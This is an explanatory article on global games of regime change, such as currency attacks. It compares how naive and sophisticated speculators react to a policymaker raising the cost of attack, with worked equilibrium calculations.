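# Naive and Sophisticated Observers of Policy: How Reading a Policy as a Signal Changes Its Deterrent Effect

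## The game: a policymaker, a crowd that may attack, and a costly defence

A central bank that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for a foreign one, often the US dollar, at a fixed rate. Speculators who expect the bank to break that promise can borrow the pegged currency, sell it for dollars at the fixed rate, and repay the loan with fewer dollars once the currency falls. If enough of them do this at once, in what economists call a currency attack, the bank runs short of dollars and has to let the currency fall. Central banks often defend a peg by raising short-term interest rates, which makes the currency more expensive to borrow. Economists use much the same theory for currency attacks, bank runs and uprisings against a government.

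The defence has a mixed record. Hong Kong raised overnight interest rates to several hundred per cent in October 1997 and kept its peg. Sweden did much the same in September 1992, but its success did not last. Drazen (2003), in *Interest Rate Defense against Speculative Attack as a Signal*, points out that borrowing costs alone cannot explain such cases. A speculator who expects the currency to lose just 0.5 per cent overnight still profits unless the annual interest rate is above 500 per cent. A moderate rise should therefore hardly matter, yet moderate rises sometimes seem to work. Drazen's explanation is that speculators also treat the rise as news about the bank. They may take it as proof of resolve, since only a committed bank would accept the harm that high rates do to its own economy. Or they may conclude that the bank is short of reserves (its stock of foreign currency) or has panicked,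 and attack harder.

Investors in Indonesia had to make this judgement in June 2026. Bank Indonesia, the central bank, raised its benchmark rate between scheduled meetings for the first time in eight years, after the rupiah hit a series of record lows. According to AsiaOne's *Indonesia hikes rates in surprise off-cycle move to prop up sinking rupiah* (2026), the bank's governor called the country's reserves "more than enough", although the bank's interventions had reduced them to their lowest level in nearly two years. The bank raised rates again the following week, and *Bank Indonesia raises rates for the second time in eight days* (Valenta, 2026) reported that analysts took the second rise as a sign of determination. Indonesia does not peg the rupiah, so the bank was defending a falling currency rather than a fixed rate, but investors faced the same problem of interpreting its actions.

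When a central bank raises interest rates, a naive speculator concludes only that attacking has become more expensive. A sophisticated speculator also considers what kind of bank would raise them. A bank that expects naive speculators but faces sophisticated ones may badly misjudge how well its defence will work.

### The order of play and the payoffs

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) introduced the standard model of this situation. It added an earlier stage, in which the policymaker can raise the cost of attacking, to the currency-attack game analysed in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998). *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) then gave the model specific formulas that allow exact calculation. The players are one policymaker, who wants to preserve a regime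 such as a currency peg or a government, and a crowd of observers, each too small to affect the outcome alone. The game has four steps.

1. Chance sets the fundamentals, θ, which are the regime's true strength. Before they learn anything, observers regard every value of θ as equally likely.
2. The policymaker learns θ and chooses a policy, r, which is the cost that each observer will pay for attacking.
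3. Each observer sees r exactly but sees θ only through a private signal, x, equal to θ plus an error. The errors differ from one observer to the next, and any error between −σ and σ is equally likely. All the observers then decide at the same moment whether to attack.
4. The policymaker sees the share of observers who attacked, A, and either keeps the regime or gives it up.

| | Regime survives | Regime falls |
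|---|---|---|
| Observer who attacks | −r | 1 − r |
| Observer who abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Policymaker | θ − A − c(r) | −c(r) |

An attacker gains 1 − r if the regime falls and loses r if it survives. If he puts the probability of collapse at p, his expected gain is p(1 − r) − (1 − p)r = p − r, so he attacks when p is greater than r. At r = 0.9, for example, he attacks only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the regime will fall.

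The policymaker incurs a cost c(r) when she sets the policy r. She has already incurred it by the last step, so it doesn't affect whether she keeps the regime. Keeping the regime is worth θ to her, minus the damage A from the attack, so she gives it up if A exceeds θ.

In this set-up θ measures both how large an attack the regime can withstand and how much the policymaker values the regime. Strength and value could easily diverge, since a country with a fragile banking system may be the one that a devaluation would hurt most. Angeletos and colleagues looked at versions that separate the two. In one, every policymaker values survival equally, and the policymakers who raise r are the weakest of those who could still be saved.

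### Why an attack is a coordination problem

Suppose θ is 0.6, r is 0.5, and everybody knows both numbers. The regime falls only if more than 60 per cent of observers attack. An observer who expects all the others to attack should join them, because he will gain 0.5. If he expects the others to stay at home, he should stay at home too, because a lone attack will fail and he will lose 0.5. Either expectation comes true if everyone holds it. Economists call this a coordination problem, because each person's best action depends on what the others do, and an attack becomes more attractive as more people join it.

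The same reasoning holds for any θ between 0 and 1. Below 0 the policymaker gives up even if nobody attacks, and above 1 she can withstand an attack by everyone. Morris and Shin similarly divide currencies into unstable, "ripe for attack" and stable, though in their model a currency is stable because the devaluation would be too small to cover the speculator's trading costs. They note that, by most accounts, the European currencies that fell in the early 1990s had been ripe for attack for at least two years before the attacks, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. A theory that allows both outcomes throughout that period cannot explain why the attacks came when they did.

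The game cannot predict deterrence either. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example shrinks a successful attacker's gain from 0.5 to 0.1, but because that is still a gain, everyone attacking and no one attacking both remain possible outcomes. This is because θ is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows θ, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. If people instead observe θ with private errors, it is no longer common knowledge. Morris and Shin proved that even small errors leave a single outcome when the policy is fixed. Angeletos and colleagues proved that several outcomes return when observers draw inferences from a policy that the policymaker chose knowing θ.

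### Signalling and equilibrium

In a signalling game, one player knows something that the others do not and acts first, and the others see the action before they respond. The first player's private information is called her type, here θ. Game theorists call it pooling when all types act alike, so that the others learn nothing from the action, and separation when different types act differently, so that the others can narrow down the type. In Drazen's simplest model, the hidden type is how strongly a government wants to avoid abandoning its peg. Only strongly committed governments will defend the peg in bad times, so speculators who see a defence in bad times can rule out the less committed ones.

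Separation requires an action that is worth its cost to some types and not to others. Every policymaker in Lukyanov's game faces the same cost c(r) for a given policy, but they differ in how much they gain from it. Suppose a rise in r costs 0.02. A policymaker whose θ is 0.01 will not raise r, since her regime is worth less than 0.02 to her even if the rise stops every attack. A policymaker whose θ is very high will not raise it either, because observers already know from their own signals that she cannot lose.

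Each side's best choice depends on the other's. An equilibrium is a set of plans and beliefs that fit together, which Angeletos and colleagues define by three conditions. At every θ, the policymaker must choose an r that is best for her, given how observers will respond. Each observer must make the best decision given his signal, the policy he sees and how the other observers behave. His beliefs about θ must also follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, applied to what the policymaker would actually do at each θ.

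Bayes' rule does not determine what observers should believe when they see a policy that no type was expected to choose. Angeletos and colleagues place two restrictions on these beliefs. An observer's beliefs must still be consistent with his own signal. He also cannot attribute the policy to a type that would have lost by choosing it however observers responded, provided that some other type could have gained. The second restriction is the "intuitive criterion" of the game theorists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps.

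### Naive and sophisticated observers

A naive observer forms his belief about θ from his private signal x alone. He thinks θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between x − σ and x + σ. The policy r affects his decision only through his payoff from attacking. A sophisticated observer starts with the same range but knows how the policymaker's choice depends on θ, so he keeps only the values of θ at which she would have chosen the r he sees.

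An observer whose signal is −0.2 when σ is 1 knows that θ is between −1.2 and 0.8. He sees that the policymaker has raised r, at a cost to her of 0.02. If he is naive, he puts a 60 per cent probability on θ being below 0, in which case the regime would fall even without an attack. If he is sophisticated, he rules this out, because no policymaker with θ below 0.02 would have raised r. He therefore believes the regime is much stronger than a naive observer would, though whether he attacks still depends on what he expects the other observers to do.

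The naive observer's only mistake is to treat the policymaker's choice of r as unrelated to θ. He knows that the others see the same r and face the same cost, he knows how their signals scatter around θ, and he correctly works out how many of them will attack at each value of θ. His assumption about the policymaker is correct if she has to set r before she learns θ. As Angeletos and colleagues note, the policy then conveys no information, so a sophisticated observer reasons the same way as a naive one.

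Behavioural game theory also studies a wider mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses "fully cursed" players, who ignore the connection between the state of the world and everyone else's actions. A fully cursed speculator would infer nothing about θ from the interest rate, and would also overlook that more speculators attack when θ is low. The naive observer makes only the error about the interest rate. People can also make this error partially, by inferring something from a policy but too little.

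A naive observer sees the policy perfectly but does not think about why the policymaker chose it. An observer who cannot see the policy may still be sophisticated. In the currency game of *Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026), a large investor can pay to defend the peg at the same moment as small traders decide whether to attack it, and the traders cannot see whether he has done so. But they know that he defends only when his own information puts the fundamentals in a middle range, and they allow for it. Angeletos and colleagues also studied agents who each see r with a private error, and those agents are not naive either, since they still draw conclusions from what they see.

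The naive observer also believes that the policymaker will do what she has announced. A speculator who doubted this might suspect that the central bank will cut rates again within days, and so expect to pay less than r for his attack. The game rules out this doubt about the price of attacking, because r is already in force when observers decide, and the naive observer knows that every attacker pays it in full.

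Naive and sophisticated observers face the same costs, so comparing them separates two effects of a policy. The direct effect is the change in attacks caused by the higher cost alone, which is the change that would occur if all observers were naive. The informational effect is the further change caused by what sophisticated observers infer about θ from the policy, and it can reduce or increase attacks.

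### The numbers

One numerical example is enough for the whole comparison. Let the policy that costs the policymaker nothing be r₀ = 0.5, so that an observer attacks only if he thinks collapse is more likely than not. Lukyanov uses c(r) = ½(r − r₀)² for the cost of a higher policy. Raising r to 0.7 then costs 0.02, the figure in the examples above, and raising it to 0.9 costs 0.08.

The private signals are either noisy (σ = 1) or precise (σ = 0.25). If they are noisy, an observer whose signal is 0.5 knows only that θ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so he can't rule out that the regime is doomed or that it is invincible. If they are precise, an observer with the same signal knows that θ lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so he can be certain that the outcome depends on how many people attack. For this r₀, Lukyanov's main result about harsher policies changes at σ = 0.5, which lies between these two values.

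The policy r must also stay below 1. An attacker can never win more than 1 − r, so at r = 1 or above he has nothing to gain even if the regime is certain to fall. Nobody attacks, whatever they believe about θ, and naive and sophisticated observers behave identically. Lukyanov's formulas would allow r to go as high as 1.5 in this example, while Angeletos and colleagues keep it strictly between 0 and 1. The limit matters because raising r to 1 would cost only 0.125, so any policymaker with θ above 0.125 could prevent every attack. Drazen's arithmetic suggests why central banks can seldom do this in practice. If speculators expect even a small devaluation overnight, the interest rate needed to make every attack unprofitable is hundreds of per cent a year.

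## The direct effect: deterrence when nobody reads the policy as a signal

Suppose that observers take r as given, as they would a fee, and don't ask why it has the value it has. Each observer then decides using only his signal and his guess about the others. A low signal encourages him to attack because the regime is probably weak and the other observers have probably seen low signals too. This suggests looking for an outcome in which everyone whose signal is below some cutoff, x̃, attacks and everyone else abstains. The regime then falls if θ is below a collapse threshold, θ̃.

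### Finding the cutoff and the threshold

Two conditions are enough to find both numbers. One of them concerns the regime. Signals spread evenly between θ − σ and θ + σ, so the share of observers below the cutoff is

A(θ) = (x̃ − θ + σ) / 2σ,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The policymaker gives up when A exceeds θ. At the threshold the two are equal:

θ̃ = (x̃ − θ̃ + σ) / 2σ.

The other condition concerns the observer whose signal is exactly x̃. He must be indifferent between attacking and abstaining, because otherwise people with slightly different signals would want to change their minds. An observer is indifferent when the probability of collapse equals r. This one thinks θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between x̃ − σ and x̃ + σ, so

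r = (θ̃ − x̃ + σ) / 2σ.

The right-hand sides of the two conditions add up to 1, and so θ̃ + r = 1. This gives the formulas that Lukyanov reports:

θ̃ = 1 − r and x̃ = (1 + 2σ)(1 − r) − σ.

The noise σ affects the cutoff but not the threshold. Angeletos and colleagues show that the threshold is 1 − r even if the errors follow another distribution, such as a bell curve.

This is because the marginal observer can infer roughly where θ is from his signal, but not whether most people saw lower or higher signals than he did. To him, the share of attackers is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If bringing down the regime takes 70 per cent of the crowd, he gives the attack a 30 per cent chance of success and joins only if r is below 0.3. A regime of strength 0.7 is therefore safe once r is above 0.3.

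### Why private errors leave a single outcome

When everybody knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, either everyone or no one may attack the regime. The derivation above gives one equilibrium with a cutoff but does not rule out others. An example with precise signals (σ = 0.25) and r = 0.5 shows why there are no others.

An observer whose signal is below 0 thinks it more likely than not that θ is negative and the regime will fall by itself, so he attacks regardless of what he expects others to do. Everyone can work out that these observers will attack and that their attacks alone will bring down any regime with θ below about 0.17. An observer with a signal below 0.17 therefore thinks collapse more likely than not, and he attacks too. With these additional attackers, regimes with θ up to 0.28 fall, so observers with signals up to 0.28 also attack. Further rounds of this reasoning raise the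 threshold to 0.35 and then 0.40.

The same reasoning works downwards. Observers with signals above 1 think the regime can probably withstand everybody, so they stay at home. Without them, no regime above 0.83 can fall, so observers with signals above 0.83 stay at home too, then those above 0.72, then those above 0.65. The two sequences meet at 0.5, so an observer attacks if his signal is below 0.5 and stays at home if it is above.

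The chain starts because observers cannot rule out that others are pessimistic. Someone whose signal is 0.5 knows that the regime is not doomed. But another person's signal may be as low as 0, and someone with that signal thinks there is an even chance that the regime is doomed.

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, introduced this kind of argument for games with two players and two actions. "Global game" is their name for a game in which each player sees the payoffs with a private error. In one of their examples, two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. If they know that θ is between 0 and 1, they may both invest or both stay out. With private errors, each invests only if his signal is above 0.5. In a symmetric game like this one, vanishing errors lead each player to the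 action that is best if the other is equally likely to do either thing. It need not be the best outcome for the players, who would both gain from investing together at any θ above 0. The crowd in the attack game also falls short of what it could achieve. Acting together it could topple any regime below 1, but it topples only those below 1 − r.

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper extended the argument to a large number of speculators. They had criticized older theories for failing to predict when an attack would come, and their model makes that prediction. With r = 0.5 and very small errors, such as σ = 0.01, nobody attacks a regime of strength 0.52 and everybody attacks one of strength 0.48. So a currency can weaken for years without being attacked, then collapse after one more small piece of bad news. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*,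 later extended the result to any number of players and actions, although the outcome in these more general games may depend on the details of the errors.

Speculators are unlikely to reason through all these rounds. With σ = 0.01, each round closes only about 2 per cent of the remaining gap, so getting within 0.05 of the answer takes more than a hundred rounds. Morris and Shin (2000) reply in *Global Games* that a much simpler rule leads to nearly the same behaviour. A player estimates θ from his signal, assumes that the share of others taking each action is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and chooses the best action given that assumption. In the attack game, he attacks if his signal is below 1 − r, which is close to the true cutoff when errors are small.

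### Conditions for the single outcome

The game assumes that observers start with no shared information about θ. If they have all read the same public forecast, several equilibria may return unless their private signals are precise enough compared with that forecast. Andrew Atkeson worked out the condition in a comment published with Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (2001), using the example of a crowd that can overwhelm riot police if enough people join in. If errors are normally distributed and the share of rioters needed equals θ, his equations guarantee a single outcome when the standard deviation of the private errors is below about 2.5 times the variance of the forecast. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the private errors must be below about 0.1. This condition is hard to meet in a country whose statistics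 everyone reads and whose reserves few people can estimate for themselves.

Atkeson also doubted that the argument would hold in a market. If people in the crowd could watch the price of an asset that pays out only if the rioters win, they could all see from an accurate price how the riot would end, and they would either all join it or all go home. People trade currencies in markets all day, so the objection has some force for currency attacks.

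A policy can also allow more than one equilibrium without conveying any information. In Lukyanov and Yosifov's currency game, for example, an investor may secretly defend the peg. If he would step in when traders behave pessimistically but not at the cutoff they would use without him, the game can have two further equilibria. The formula 1 − r therefore holds only if the policy is uninformative and attackers face a cost that they can all see and that does not change with θ.

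### What a higher cost achieves

When r rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the collapse threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2, so the measure saves every regime with strength between 0.2 and 0.5. For example, if signals are noisy (σ = 1), 55 per cent of observers attack a regime of strength 0.4 when r is 0.5, and it falls. When r is 0.8, only 10 per cent attack, and it survives.

Much of this deterrence comes from what observers expect of one another. With precise signals, the rise in r lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.05. If each observer reacted only to his own higher cost and expected the others to act as before, the cutoff would fall only to 0.35. The remaining two-thirds of the drop comes from feedback between observers. Each realises that the others will hold back, so an attack is less likely to succeed, and this makes them all hold back still more. With noisy signals, this feedback accounts for one-third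 of the drop. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) describes the same feedback for subsidies in global games and finds that even small subsidies have clear effects on the outcome. Naive observers take part in the feedback fully, so it belongs to the direct effect.

Morris and Shin make a similar point about reserves. The main benefit of extra reserves, they argue, is that speculators who see the central bank add to them expect other speculators to be less aggressive. Counting the occasions on which the extra reserves would decide whether a peg survives misses this benefit. Morris and Shin also calculate the effect of penalizing early withdrawals from a bank. In their example, depositors run on the bank whenever they expect its long-term investment to yield a (logarithmic) return below 0.5, although running is wasteful at any return above 0. A penalty of about 39 per cent would stop the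 wasteful runs, but it would also hurt depositors who need their money early. This calculation would be impossible if everyone knew the return, because the penalty would then only shift the range of returns in which both a run and no run are possible.

Morris and Shin's 1998 paper wrongly implied that direct capital controls, which raise the number of speculators an attack needs, would do little when speculators had precise information. Its formula for very small errors made the threshold depend on the speculators' reward and cost, but not on how many of them an attack needed. In a comment on the paper, Frank Heinemann (2000) showed that the formula holds only when an attack needs exactly half of the speculators. The correct condition is (1 − a)R = t, where a is the share of speculators needed, R is the reward for success and t is the cost of attacking. Capital controls therefore remain effective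 even against well-informed speculators, and Morris and Shin accepted the correction. In the game here, a is θ, R is 1 and t is r, so Heinemann's condition becomes 1 − θ = r, which matches the threshold found above.

Raising r to 0.8 also costs the policymaker 0.045. When signals are noisy and the regime's strength θ is just above 0.2, the attack is almost as large as the regime's value to her, and the difference is less than the cost of the measure. For θ up to 0.6, her payoff from the measure is 1.5θ − 0.345, which is positive only if θ is above 0.23. She uses the measure when θ is between 0.23 and about 1.41. Above that range, too few people would attack without the measure to justify its cost.

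### The best policy against naive observers

So far r could take only two values, but a central bank can usually choose how far to raise its interest rate. The next question is what r a policymaker who knows θ would choose if her observers were naive. Lukyanov does not calculate this, so the calculation here is original, though based on his formulas.

For a given r, the share of observers who attack is ((1 + 2σ)(1 − r) − θ) / 2σ. With σ = 1, each extra 0.01 on r takes another 1.5 per cent of the crowd out of the attack, which is worth 0.015 to a policymaker who keeps her regime. The same 0.01 never costs her more than 0.005 while r is below 1. If it pays her to defend at all, she therefore goes on raising r until nobody attacks, and then stops. The attack disappears at

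r = 1 − θ / (1 + 2σ).

She uses this policy if it is above r₀ and costs less than θ, and otherwise stays at r₀. The table gives the results for noisy signals.

| Strength θ | Share attacking at r₀ = 0.5 | Her payoff at r₀ | Policy she chooses | Her payoff with that policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0 (regime falls) | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.555 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
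| 1.2 | 15% | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.195 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 1.50 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

In the row for θ = 0.6, setting r = 0.8 puts the cutoff at −0.4, which is also the lowest possible signal, so nobody attacks. If she chose r = 0.79 instead, the cutoff would rise to −0.37 and 1.5 per cent of observers would attack. She would save 0.003 on the policy but lose 0.015 to the attack. Raising r to 0.81 would add 0.003 to the policy's cost without deterring anyone else, since nobody attacks at 0.8.

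Lukyanov writes that a higher cost of attacking, r, "always seems beneficial" against naive agents. This is true of the number of attackers, which never rises with r, but the policymaker's own payoff falls once r passes the point where the attack disappears.

A very weak policymaker does not defend the regime. With σ = 1, if θ is below about 0.11, the policy needed to save the regime costs more than the regime is worth to her. At θ of about 0.11, she would have to raise r to 0.96, at a cost of 0.11. With precise signals, this threshold is slightly lower, at about 0.10. A policymaker who believes her observers are naive therefore expects nearly every regime with a positive θ to survive. If she could not move r from 0.5, she would expect to lose every regime with θ below 0.5.

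The table also shows that the weaker policymaker chooses the harsher policy, because her observers have seen lower signals and are harder to deter. Anyone who knew how she chose could calculate θ from r. An r of 0.8 would mean a strength of 0.6, and an r of 0.9 a strength of 0.3. A naive observer with a signal of 0 who sees r = 0.8 doesn't make this calculation. He treats r only as a deterrent and still believes that θ could be anything from −1 to 1. Her policy is therefore the best one only as long as observers don't calculate θ from it, and sophisticated observers would not respond to it as she expects.

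### When the naive prediction is correct

The naive prediction, a collapse threshold of 1 − r, also holds for sophisticated observers when the policymaker set r before she knew θ. For example, a law may have fixed the cost of attacking years before anyone could tell how strong the regime would be. Some policymakers may therefore want to commit early.

The prediction also holds when somebody else imposes r for reasons unrelated to the regime. Morris and Shin's 1998 paper discusses the proposal to throw "sand" into the wheels of international finance by making currency trades more expensive. If an international agreement taxed trades in every currency at the same rate, speculators would learn nothing from the tax about any one central bank, and it would have only the direct effect on attacks. The same tax might have a different effect if one government introduced it alone while its reserves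 were running low. Speculators would pay the same tax per trade, but they would have reason to ask why the government had acted.

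## Full inference: what a raised policy reveals in equilibrium

A government that unilaterally taxes currency trades must think the tax is worth the cost. Sophisticated observers can learn something about θ from this alone, before they consider how anyone will respond. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, costs the policymaker 0.045. She would not raise r if her θ were below 0.045, or if it were so high that every observer's own signal showed she could not lose. With noisy signals (σ = 1), this happens when θ is above 3, so observers who see r = 0.8 can conclude that θ is between 0.045 and 3. With precise signals (σ = 0.25), the upper limit is 1.5.

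A policymaker inside this range raises r only if she would otherwise face a large enough attack. The size of that attack depends on what observers infer when she leaves r alone, and their inference depends on which policymakers they expect to raise it. Angeletos and colleagues proved that many combinations of policymakers' plans and observers' beliefs are consistent with each other, so the game has many equilibria.

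The policies that work best against naive observers do not form an equilibrium when observers are sophisticated. Against naive observers with noisy signals, a policymaker with θ = 0.6 chooses r = 0.8 and one with θ = 0.9 chooses r = 0.7. If sophisticated observers expected this and stayed at home at both levels, the weaker policymaker would switch to 0.7 and save 0.025. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, proved for a wider class of games that all the policymakers who raise r in a given equilibrium raise it to the same level, and that nobody attacks once they have. A policymaker can predict exactly how large the attack will be, so she never raises r if the regime will fall anyway. Observers who see a raised r therefore know that the regime will survive, and they stay at home. She then has no reason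 to raise r above the lowest level that has this effect.

### An equilibrium in which nobody raises r

In the inactive-policy equilibrium, every observer attacks if his signal is below 0.5 and ignores r. The regime then falls if θ is below 0.5, whatever the policymaker does. Raising r would only make her worse off, so she leaves it at 0.5, as would a policymaker of any other strength. Because every policymaker chooses 0.5, observers learn nothing from it and respond just as naive observers would.

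It is less obvious that observers who saw a rise to 0.8 would be right to ignore it. An attack at that cost is worthwhile only if the regime is more than 80 per cent likely to fall. With noisy signals, an observer whose signal is 0.4 would put the chance that θ is below 0.5 at 55 per cent, which is enough for an attack at r = 0.5 but far too little at r = 0.8. He would still attack only if the rise itself, taken as bad news about the regime, lifted his estimate above 80 per cent. The higher cost still deters him directly, but the informational effect cancels this. Bayes' rule allows this belief because no policymaker was expected to raise r.

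In this equilibrium, a policymaker with θ = 0.3 would be willing to pay 0.045 to save a regime worth 0.3 to her, but if she paid it, 60 per cent of observers would still attack and she would lose both the regime and the money. So she does nothing, and observers never see a rise that might have changed their minds. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, in which observers' expectations determine both whether they attack and which policy is best for her.

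### An equilibrium in which regimes of intermediate strength raise r

Suppose observers do not attack when they see r₁ = 0.8, but when they see a lower r, they attack if their signal is below some cutoff x′. Policymakers with θ between θ₁ and θ₂ raise r to 0.8, and the rest leave it at r₀ = 0.5. For these plans to form an equilibrium, the policymakers at θ₁ and θ₂ and the observer with signal x′ must each be indifferent between their two actions. These three conditions determine θ₁, θ₂ and x′.

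The weakest policymaker who raises r has strength θ₁. If she leaves r alone, her regime falls and she gets 0. If she raises it, nobody attacks and she gets θ₁ − c(r₁). She is indifferent if

θ₁ = c(r₁) = ½(r₁ − r₀)².

The strongest policymaker who raises r, at θ₂, would keep her regime either way. Her choice is between paying c(r₁) and suffering the damage from an attack by every observer whose signal is below x′. She is indifferent if

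c(r₁) = (x′ − θ₂ + σ) / 2σ.

The third person is the observer whose signal is exactly x′ and who sees that r is still 0.5. His signal puts θ between x′ − σ and x′ + σ, but he can strike out every value between θ₁ and θ₂, because a policymaker in that range would have raised r. Two strips remain. In the lower one, of length θ₁ − x′ + σ, the regime falls, and in the upper one, of length x′ + σ − θ₂, it survives. He is indifferent if the lower strip makes up a share r₀ of the two together:

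r₀ = (θ₁ − x′ + σ) / (θ₁ − θ₂ + 2σ).

To solve these, note that the strongest policymaker's condition makes the upper strip 2σθ₁ long, since c(r₁) equals θ₁. The observer's condition then makes the lower strip 2σθ₁r₀/(1 − r₀) long. Adding the two lengths and rearranging gives the formulas in Lukyanov's version of the game:

θ₂ = 2σ + [1 − 2σ/(1 − r₀)] θ₁ and x′ = θ₂ + σ(2θ₁ − 1).

For r₁ = 0.8, θ₁ is 0.045 regardless of the noise. With noisy signals, θ₂ is 1.865 and the cutoff x′ is 0.955. With precise signals, θ₂ is 0.5 and x′ is about 0.27. In the noisy case, an observer whose signal is 0.955 knows that θ is between −0.045 and 1.955. He rules out everything from 0.045 to 1.865, which leaves two intervals of length 0.09. He therefore thinks collapse and survival are equally likely, and at r = 0.5 he is indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

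The table shows what policymakers of different strengths do in the noisy case.

| Strength θ | Share attacking if r stays at 0.5 | Her payoff at r = 0.5 | Her payoff at r = 0.8 | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96% | 0 (regime falls) | −0.015 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 0 (regime falls) | 0.255 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.955 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | 8% | 1.72 | 1.755 | 0.8 |
| 1.9 | 3% | 1.87 | 1.855 | 0.5 |

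Only policymakers with θ between 0.045 and about 0.65 need to raise the policy to survive. Those with θ from about 0.65 up to 1.865 would survive the attack without raising it, but they are better off preventing the attack.

When r is fixed, the observers who think the regime is probably doomed start the chain of attacks. A rise to 0.8 leaves no such observers, because everyone now knows that θ is at least 0.045 and knows that the others know it too. If no one attacks, any regime of positive strength survives, so each observer is right not to attack.

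With precise signals, an attack by everyone would also be self-fulfilling after the rise. Observers who see the rise know that θ is between 0.045 and 0.5, and no regime in that range can survive if everyone attacks. But a policymaker who expected everyone to attack would not have raised r, so not attacking is the only reaction consistent with her decision.

In this equilibrium observers also learn something when r stays at 0.5. When signals are noisy, an observer whose signal is 0.8 puts the chance of collapse at 35 per cent in the inactive-policy equilibrium and does not attack. Here he reasons that θ lies between −0.2 and 1.8, and that any policymaker with θ between 0.045 and 1.8 would have raised r. Since r is still 0.5, he concludes that θ is below 0.045 and the regime is about to fall, so he attacks. A policymaker with θ = 1.2 who leaves r at 0.5 would face an attack by 15 per cent of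 observers if nobody expected her to raise it, but by 38 per cent if they did.

Precise signals can reverse the inference. An observer whose signal is 0.4 knows that θ is between 0.15 and 0.65. If he expects policymakers with θ between 0.045 and 0.5 to raise r, and this one has not, her θ must be above 0.5. He therefore does not attack, although he would in the inactive-policy equilibrium.

### Three predictions for the same policy

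The same rise to 0.8 can now have three different results, depending on the observers. The attack shares in the table are for noisy signals.

| Observers | Collapse threshold at r = 0.8 | Share attacking if θ = 0.1 | Share attacking if θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.2 | 25% (regime falls) | 15% (regime survives) |
| Sophisticated, inactive-policy equilibrium | 0.5 | 70% (regime falls) | 60% (regime falls) |
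| Sophisticated, active-policy equilibrium | 0.045 | 0% (regime survives) | 0% (regime survives) |

The direct effect of raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 is to lower the collapse threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. The informational effect lowers it by a further 0.155 in the active-policy equilibrium, but raises it by 0.3 in the inactive-policy equilibrium, back to 0.5, so there the policy deters nobody.

A policymaker who assumes her observers are naive can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic about raising the policy. If her θ is 0.1, she will assume the regime is lost when raising the policy to 0.8 might have saved it. If her θ is 0.3, she will expect the increase to work but may still lose the regime.

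The theory does not settle which of the two sophisticated predictions is right. Observers could also coordinate on a raised level other than 0.8. In this example, any level between 0.5 and 1 supports its own active-policy equilibrium, with a collapse threshold equal to that level's cost to the policymaker, which is at most 0.125. So every regime with θ between 0 and 0.5 survives in some equilibria and falls in others. Angeletos and colleagues show that more precise signals don't change this range, however small σ becomes. When r was fixed, by contrast, private errors left a single outcome for every θ. That was most of the appeal of global games, because economists could use the single outcome to predict a policy's effect. When the policymaker chooses r knowing θ, economists can no longer find that effect by changing r in the formula 1 − r.

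### Why it takes a signal and a crowd

If the policymaker has to set r before she learns θ, her choice reveals nothing and the formula 1 − r holds again. Replacing the small observers with one speculator who controls all their money also restores a single outcome. He can bring down any regime with θ below 1 on his own, and he profits from doing so at any r below 1. When his signals are precise, any signal below 0.75 makes him sure that θ is below 1, so he attacks whatever the policy. As his errors shrink, the outcome approaches the rule that the regime falls if θ is below 1.

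Unlike a speculator who can win alone, a small speculator who knows that θ is 0.3 has a use for a public cue, because his attack is profitable only if at least 30 per cent of the others join him. He may well know already that the regime is neither doomed nor invincible, but everyone else also sees r rise, and everyone may take it as the cue not to attack.

This result does not depend on the higher cost of attacking. In the three conditions above, r₁ appears only through c(r₁), the policymaker's cost of raising r. Suppose she instead left r at 0.5 and publicly destroyed something worth 0.045 to her, which economists call money burning. The conditions would have the same solution. When signals are noisy, policymakers with θ from 0.045 to 1.865 would burn the money, and observers who saw them do it would not attack. Naive observers would ignore it, since attacking would cost them the same as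 before. Angeletos and colleagues take this as evidence that a policy's signalling role matters more for their result than its effect on attackers' payoffs. It also makes precise Drazen's suggestion that speculators respect a central bank for accepting harm to its own economy.

However, money burning deters attacks only if observers interpret it as a sign of strength. In the inactive-policy equilibrium, they would attack as before, and the policymaker would have wasted 0.045.

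Signalling to a crowd doesn't always lead to several equilibria. Kyriazis and Lou (2023), in *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault*, study a leader who knows θ and a team of followers who each have a private signal of it. The leader decides whether to invest, and the followers see her choice before they decide. Anyone who invests gets θ plus the share of the others who invest, minus 1, and anyone who stays out gets 0. If the followers' signals are imprecise enough, the only outcome is that the leader invests when θ is positive and the followers copy her, whatever their own signals. If their signals are precise, they may worry that the others will not follow, and a leader who foresees this may not invest even though she knows that everyone would gain if they all invested. An earlier draft, *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2022), attributes the difference from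 the currency game partly to motives, because the leader and her followers want the same thing, while a central bank and the speculators who attack it do not.

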